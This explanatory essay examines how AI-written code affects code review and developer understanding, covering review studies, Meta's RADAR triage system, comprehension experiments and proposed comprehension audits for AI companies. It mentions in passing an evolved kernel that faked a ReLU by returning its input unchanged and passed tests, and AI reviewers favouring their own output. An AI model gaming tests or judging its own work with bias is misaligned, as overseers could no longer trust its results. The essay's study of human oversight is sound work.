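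A reviewer can read every line of a change and still miss its effect elsewhere. One participant described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have introduced a fault in how nearly everyone views mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. Catching it required knowing the surrounding product, which people learn partly by reviewing other changes.

Other results are more encouraging. Developers agreed by 71% to 14% that their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, partly because AI tools now catch many small faults. Descriptions that lacked necessary context had become less common, presumably because AI writes them too. Developers were split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), but they agreed by 62% to 19% that it felt less like mentoring.

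### AI reviewers for AI-written code

Many companies have responded by automating review as well. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The software company StrongDM goes further and tells agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", in instructions quoted by Newman and colleagues.

There is reasonable evidence that AI reviewers catch real faults. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the sample can't show how many faults people catch that Claude would miss. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

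In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest review queues are the most likely to try it.

AI reviewers' suggestions are also less useful on average than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's length and complexity more than the human ones did. The low adoption rate is partly encouraging, because it suggests that somebody is judging the suggestions before accepting them.

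*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined who reviews agent-written code on GitHub. Of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had been reviewed only by AI. People took part in reviewing about one in six. These figures are much less alarming when compared with human-written code in the same projects, where people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because someone can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

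In the shared projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' code told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of human comments on code written by people. A reviewer may have to read the code closely to give such an instruction, or may only have to glance at a red warning.

An agent that misunderstood a request may review its own code with the same misunderstanding and find it correct. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work is another reason to doubt such reviews. Even a perfect AI reviewer would only catch faults, and people would still have to read something to learn how the code works. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing had become passing comments back to language models, and that no colleague learned from the comments.

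### Nobody reads compiler output either

Some programmers think reading AI-written code is a passing phase. *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, a blog post, compares coding agents with compilers, whose machine instructions almost nobody now inspects. The post calls abstraction "a license to forget". Nobody could write an app while keeping the operating system, the processor and its physics in mind, so people have to choose which layer to understand.

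On this view, the specification should become what people read and maintain, and an agent can regenerate the code if it is wrong or out of date. According to the post, agents still make too many mistakes for this to work in most cases, but it already works for some kinds of app.

But the comparison has a weakness that better agents won't remove. A compiler translates a program whose behaviour the programmer has already decided, whereas an agent usually starts from a request that leaves a lot open. Someone might ask for a button that lets customers cancel an order, without saying whether they can cancel after the parcel has left the warehouse, whether they get the delivery charge back, or whether a cancelled order still counts towards a loyalty discount. The agent has to decide each of these, and the code may be the only complete record of what it chose. A programmer writing the feature by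 hand would have run into at least some of these questions and asked.

The agent's code could have no errors and still refund a delivery charge that the shop never meant to refund. Newman and colleagues quote a reviewer who often finds additions like this, asks the author "do we mean to do that?", and is frequently told no.

A defender of the compiler argument could reply that people should write fuller specifications or have the agent list its choices for approval. Both would help, but a specification that settled every detail would be about as long as the program, and a list is useful only if it includes the choices that matter. An agent that fails to identify the loyalty discount as important may leave it out. The faster kernels described earlier avoided this problem because a reference implementation, which an ordinary pull request lacks, had already settled what they should compute.

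Some of Meta's tools make mechanical changes, such as renaming a function wherever it appears, without using a language model. Under Meta's rules, engineers approve the procedure once, and nobody has to review each resulting change. The compiler argument works well for these tools. When a language model generates the changes, the rules require each one to pass its own checks, because the output may vary from case to case.

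The blog post also acknowledges that the present stage is awkward for people. It draws on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation, which observed that machines take over routine work and leave people to handle rare and difficult failures. Operators then get little practice that would prepare them for those failures. A programmer who only approves an agent's code is in much the same position.

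### Rubber-stamping or sensible triage

The lower number of review comments per line in open-source projects could come from rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve changes without really examining them, or from triage, where they decide which changes need careful reading and spend less time on the others.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025. On average, each person approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

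Yu and colleagues think this fits habit better than well-founded trust. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less, especially those whose approval rates rose most. But comments mostly record objections, so if the code had improved, a reviewer who read every line would also have approved more and commented less. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so their results don't rule out well-founded trust.

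Some developers describe rubber-stamping. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from online discussions, quotes one who writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Untidy code used to be a sign that the author had been careless, but AI-written code tends to look tidy even when it is wrong. The paper also proposes that sceptical reviewers read more deeply and more slowly, but it doesn't measure either effect.

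*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) puts the size of that dataset at 278,790 review conversations. The extra rounds are evidence that reviewers were not approving everything automatically. The agents may simply have needed more correction, but somebody still had to notice what needed correcting.

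Code review was never as thorough as the ideal. Houck cites a 2016 study of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. Reviewers already often argued about trivial points and left serious ones unexamined. Some of the apparent decline in review may be an old weakness that larger code changes have made worse.

Meta's RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues describe, is the clearest case of deliberate triage. It merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer.

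1. It identifies whether a person, an AI agent or a mechanical tool wrote the change.
2. It excludes sensitive code, and kinds of automated task that have caused incidents.
3. A model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can continue. For AI tasks with a good record, the limit can be the safest 50%.
4. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors or security flaws. It has to be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
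5. Automated checks run before the change merges. A change that fails at any stage goes to a person.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed the merged changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. The comparison favors RADAR because the system selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble whoever reviewed them, such as removals of unused code. Still, the results show that Meta can identify many changes that are safe to merge without a person reading them, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

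Few organizations seem to ration attention this carefully. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% said their organizations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code, and only 22% said they tracked faults that reached users. Without such records, a team can't easily tell whether its reviewers skipped the right changes. A direct test would pick approved changes at random, give each to a fresh reviewer with plenty of time, and count the serious faults the first reviewer had missed. None of these studies ran such a test, so the evidence that people read less closely is much stronger than the evidence that more faults get through as a result.

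Even if triage lets no faults through, people may end up knowing less about the code. Adams and colleagues analysed how knowledge spreads through review at Meta and judged the trade-off favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people usually review. They warn that the balance may change as RADAR takes on more. An engineer learns little from approving the deletion of unused code, but could learn a lot from reviewing a safe, well-designed change to a part of the product they will later have to repair.

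## Testing whether developers can explain AI-assisted work

Comment counts and survey answers are only indirect evidence of what programmers understand. Researchers can test understanding more directly by taking away the AI tools and asking programmers questions. Several teams have done this in experiments, and Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to do it inside AI companies and to have the power to halt a release.

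### A quiz on an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One had to print a line every second while other functions ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a correct solution to either task.

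Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code that uses it, and finding errors in that code. The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 67%, according to the software engineer Addy Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 100 experiments. All 26 people in the AI group finished both programs, while four of the 26 in the other group ran out of time, but the AI group was not significantly faster.

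The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned a lot by fixing these errors themselves, especially those caused by misusing Trio.

Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the result goes against the company's commercial interest. But the quiz tested what participants had learned about Trio and had no questions about their own programs. Participants also had less reason to learn the library than someone who needed it for a job.

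Members of the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of them into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
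| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Shen and Tamkin randomized only who had the assistant, and participants chose how to use it, so the study can't establish that asking only conceptual questions protects understanding. People who worked this way did about as well as the group without AI, but someone who was curious about Trio, or who already knew similar libraries, might have asked better questions and would probably have scored well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore treats the average effect as causal and the differences between usage patterns as descriptive. The groups for each pattern are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

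Other trials of AI and learning have the same limitation. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), researchers randomize which interface people use, but not how they think while using it. A better test of the conceptual-question pattern would randomly assign some people an assistant that answers questions but refuses to write code.

### Questions about people's own code

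In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues questioned 69 students, researchers and professional developers about code they had just produced. Each participant did one programming task using any AI tools they liked and another without AI, and had up to 75 minutes for each. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions, mostly because they were trivial or made no sense. Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use AI.

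The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for experience, task and code length, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58. For someone who would have answered 90% of questions correctly without AI, this means answering about 84% correctly with it. The effect was clear for open questions, such as why someone had chosen an approach, but it could have been chance for questions about where in the code something happened.

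People lost more understanding when AI did more of the work. In one task, master's students wrote tests for a film catalogue. Those with AI typically finished the task, while those without it finished less than half. But the AI users answered only 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for the students without AI. Only a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are unreliable.

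In the newest experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, without being told that a comprehension test would follow. The researchers then planted faults in both methods, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their handwritten code, 80% in their AI-assisted code, and 66.9% in a method they had never seen. They had therefore learned something about the AI-assisted code, but less than they would have by writing it themselves.

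On tasks this small, using the chat model seems worthwhile. It saved about ten minutes of programming, and people then spent about half a minute longer searching for the faults. The risk is that people make the same trade in a large system without noticing what they give up. Of 33 participants, 18 rated their understanding of both pieces of code the same. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

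Most of these participants used chat assistants, which involve people more than coding agents do. Oertel and colleagues describe a study in which students who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than students who used a chatbot. They also mention an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

Developers' poor understanding of their own code may matter less if other people can still work with it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) measured how long developers took to extend code that someone else had written. Extending code that habitual AI users had written with AI took an estimated 13% less time than extending code written without it. The uncertainty is large, from 45% less time to 33% more, but the estimate gives no sign that AI-assisted code is harder for others to extend.

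In the experiments, people fairly consistently understood code less well when AI wrote it for them, with losses ranging from slight to severe. None of the experiments followed a team for months, so they can't show whether small losses add up.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Several writers think teams can build software faster than they can understand it. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the resulting loss of understanding about what a program does and why "cognitive debt". Willison (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, quotes her account of a student team that, by week seven or eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. In Naur's terms,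 they had lost the theory of their program, although the team was still intact. The programmer Jason Gorman and Osmani have both written about a nearly identical idea, "comprehension debt", which Osmani defines as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. People notice messy code because it slows them down, but code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test. The debt metaphor applies better to code that people will have to change than to kernels they will soon replace.

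### How a comprehension audit works

Companies don't currently measure this debt. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would measure it by oral examination, rather like a thesis defence. Outside auditors would work within an AI company for months, follow its research and choose contributions to examine.

A contribution is a meaningful unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It might be a new training recipe, a dataset, a faster system, or an experiment and its conclusions. It can consist of hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

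The auditors first study the contribution without telling the contributors, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The depth of explanation required depends on the subject.

| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it |
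| Familiarity | The key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | What happens inside an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

For each important point, at least one person present must be able to answer questions. The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors have to say if they learned something afterwards.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Teams get a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gaps, if the gaps are in less critical areas or were left by someone who recently quit. A single critical gap causes a failure. The company must then pause work on the contribution and the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that people have closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release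 anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead answers that the software excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A broken run could therefore beat a complete one on tests it never took. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

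In the other case, an engineer repeats a benchmark after a suspicious result and reports only the second run. The engineer doesn't know what went wrong in the first run and admits they can't justify omitting it. The engineer still passes because they know what happened and can reason about it, and the auditors treat poor scientific judgment separately. By the same standard, a researcher who accepted GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding about missing answers could pass if they knew about the token budget and the runs that had ended early. Someone who knew only the conclusion would probably fail. A pass therefore means only that people were in a position to notice a mistake.

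### How many audits a company would need

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. The arithmetic is the same as for random tests of a faulty kernel. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *q* of finding at least one failure is therefore

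*q* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Rearranging gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *q*. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *f*).

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, they need *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 ≈ 16.01 audits, which rounds up to 17.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
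|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. But the formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they miss half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, so auditors would learn little about the rest of the company from 17 audits of one struggling team.

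Even if 16% of contributions would fail, 17 audits in a row would all pass about one time in twenty. At a company where only 5% would fail, there is still a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits, so a single failure is weak evidence of a general loss of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues intend auditors to treat it as a reason to look more closely.

### Thresholds and retrospectives

The idea of a minimum level of understanding comes from Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", below which people still approve what AI does but no longer provide meaningful oversight. They break it down into people's capacity to verify results, ways of working with AI that preserve comprehension, and institutions that support both. They also suggest periodic checks without AI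 help. Bodkin and colleagues add practical details, such as who asks the questions and what happens after a bad answer. Neither team has evidence about where the threshold should lie. The audit rubrics set it by judgment, at roughly what a competent human-led team would already know.

Chan and colleagues propose reviewing past defects in what they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives, but these can reveal a problem only after the harm is done. An audit can catch a team that doesn't understand its work before anything breaks, though it may also halt sound work. Companies could use both methods and compare the results. If contributions that failed audits later proved to have more serious defects than those that passed, this would be good evidence that the audits measure something important. Otherwise, it would be hard to justify halting work because of a failed audit.

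### Objections to the audits

People might cram for the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unscripted follow-up questions to expose this. These should catch rehearsed answers, but a capable engineer can learn a lot in a few days, and auditors will often struggle to tell when someone learned something. Cramming at least leaves someone who understands the work, but the sample would then overstate how well people understand the contributions nobody examined.

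People who expect an audit might also pay attention earlier. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a memory test when it was a surprise, but hardly worse when they knew it was coming. If this carries over to research, audits might do more good by getting people to prepare than by uncovering failures.

Another worry is that a company will scapegoat engineers for systems that its own deadlines gave them no time to understand. Bodkin and colleagues reply that responsibility is collective, that the company has to fix the problem, and that a poor answer must not affect anyone's performance review. These protections are sensible, but colleagues will still know whose answer delayed the release, and a rule against retaliation can't do much about that.

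The audits themselves would take little time. A pilot of 22 would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and would take only about 150 hours of the company's time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. Researchers would need more time than that to keep up with their agents. At OpenAI, where an average researcher's agents do several workdays of work per day, that could mean running fewer agents. Bodkin and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they designed the audits to counter the pressure to automate. Skilled auditors may be harder to find than funding, because they have to be as expert as the people they question, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

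Competition is a more serious problem. A company that pauses after a failed audit may fall behind one that has no audits, so each company has a reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither company has agreed to let these evaluators test what its staff understand, let alone stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest remedy would be a requirement that binds all competing companies. Without one, voluntary audits seem most likely to survive only as advice.

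Finally, nobody has tried a comprehension audit. The proposed pilot would not bind the company, and would test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. That would show whether the grading is consistent, but auditors who agree could both be fooled. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found no gaps, the company could not tell whether its staff understood their work or the audit had missed the gaps. The company could include a few contributions whose presenters had deliberately not studied them until the auditors gave notice. If the auditors passed those, the company would know that the method was failing.

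### What the engineer of an evolved kernel would have to explain

A faster system counts as a contribution, so auditors could pick a kernel that an automated search had found. Most of their questions would be about the search and its evaluator. The engineer would have to say what the search rewarded, how closely a kernel's output had to match the reference, and why that was close enough. The engineer would also have to explain how the kernel behaves on input sizes outside the tests, on undefined numbers and on a different chip. They would only need to be familiar with the claimed speedup, but that includes knowing whether the PyTorch baseline used its ordinary fast settings. They wouldn't have to explain why the language model had suggested the winning edit.

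The engineers who sped up Google's encryption code could probably pass such a test, because they could explain what made the code faster and why the change was safe.

The rubric requires contributors to explain why their code works, with an exception only for the inside of AI models. Read strictly, it would fail an engineer who has an opaque kernel and a proof that it matches its reference, and the company would have to withhold a kernel that may well be more reliable than one somebody understands. That seems too strict. Auditors could reasonably accept the proof in place of an account of the kernel's inner workings, as long as the engineer deeply understood the reference, the proof's assumptions, and the tests for anything the proof left out, such as rounding. The software in the first fictional case would not qualify for this exemption, because nobody had written down what it should do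 with a run that stopped early.

An auditor applying even this looser standard would have caught the fake ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. The auditor could have asked what range of numbers the tests covered, and then what the kernel returns for −1.
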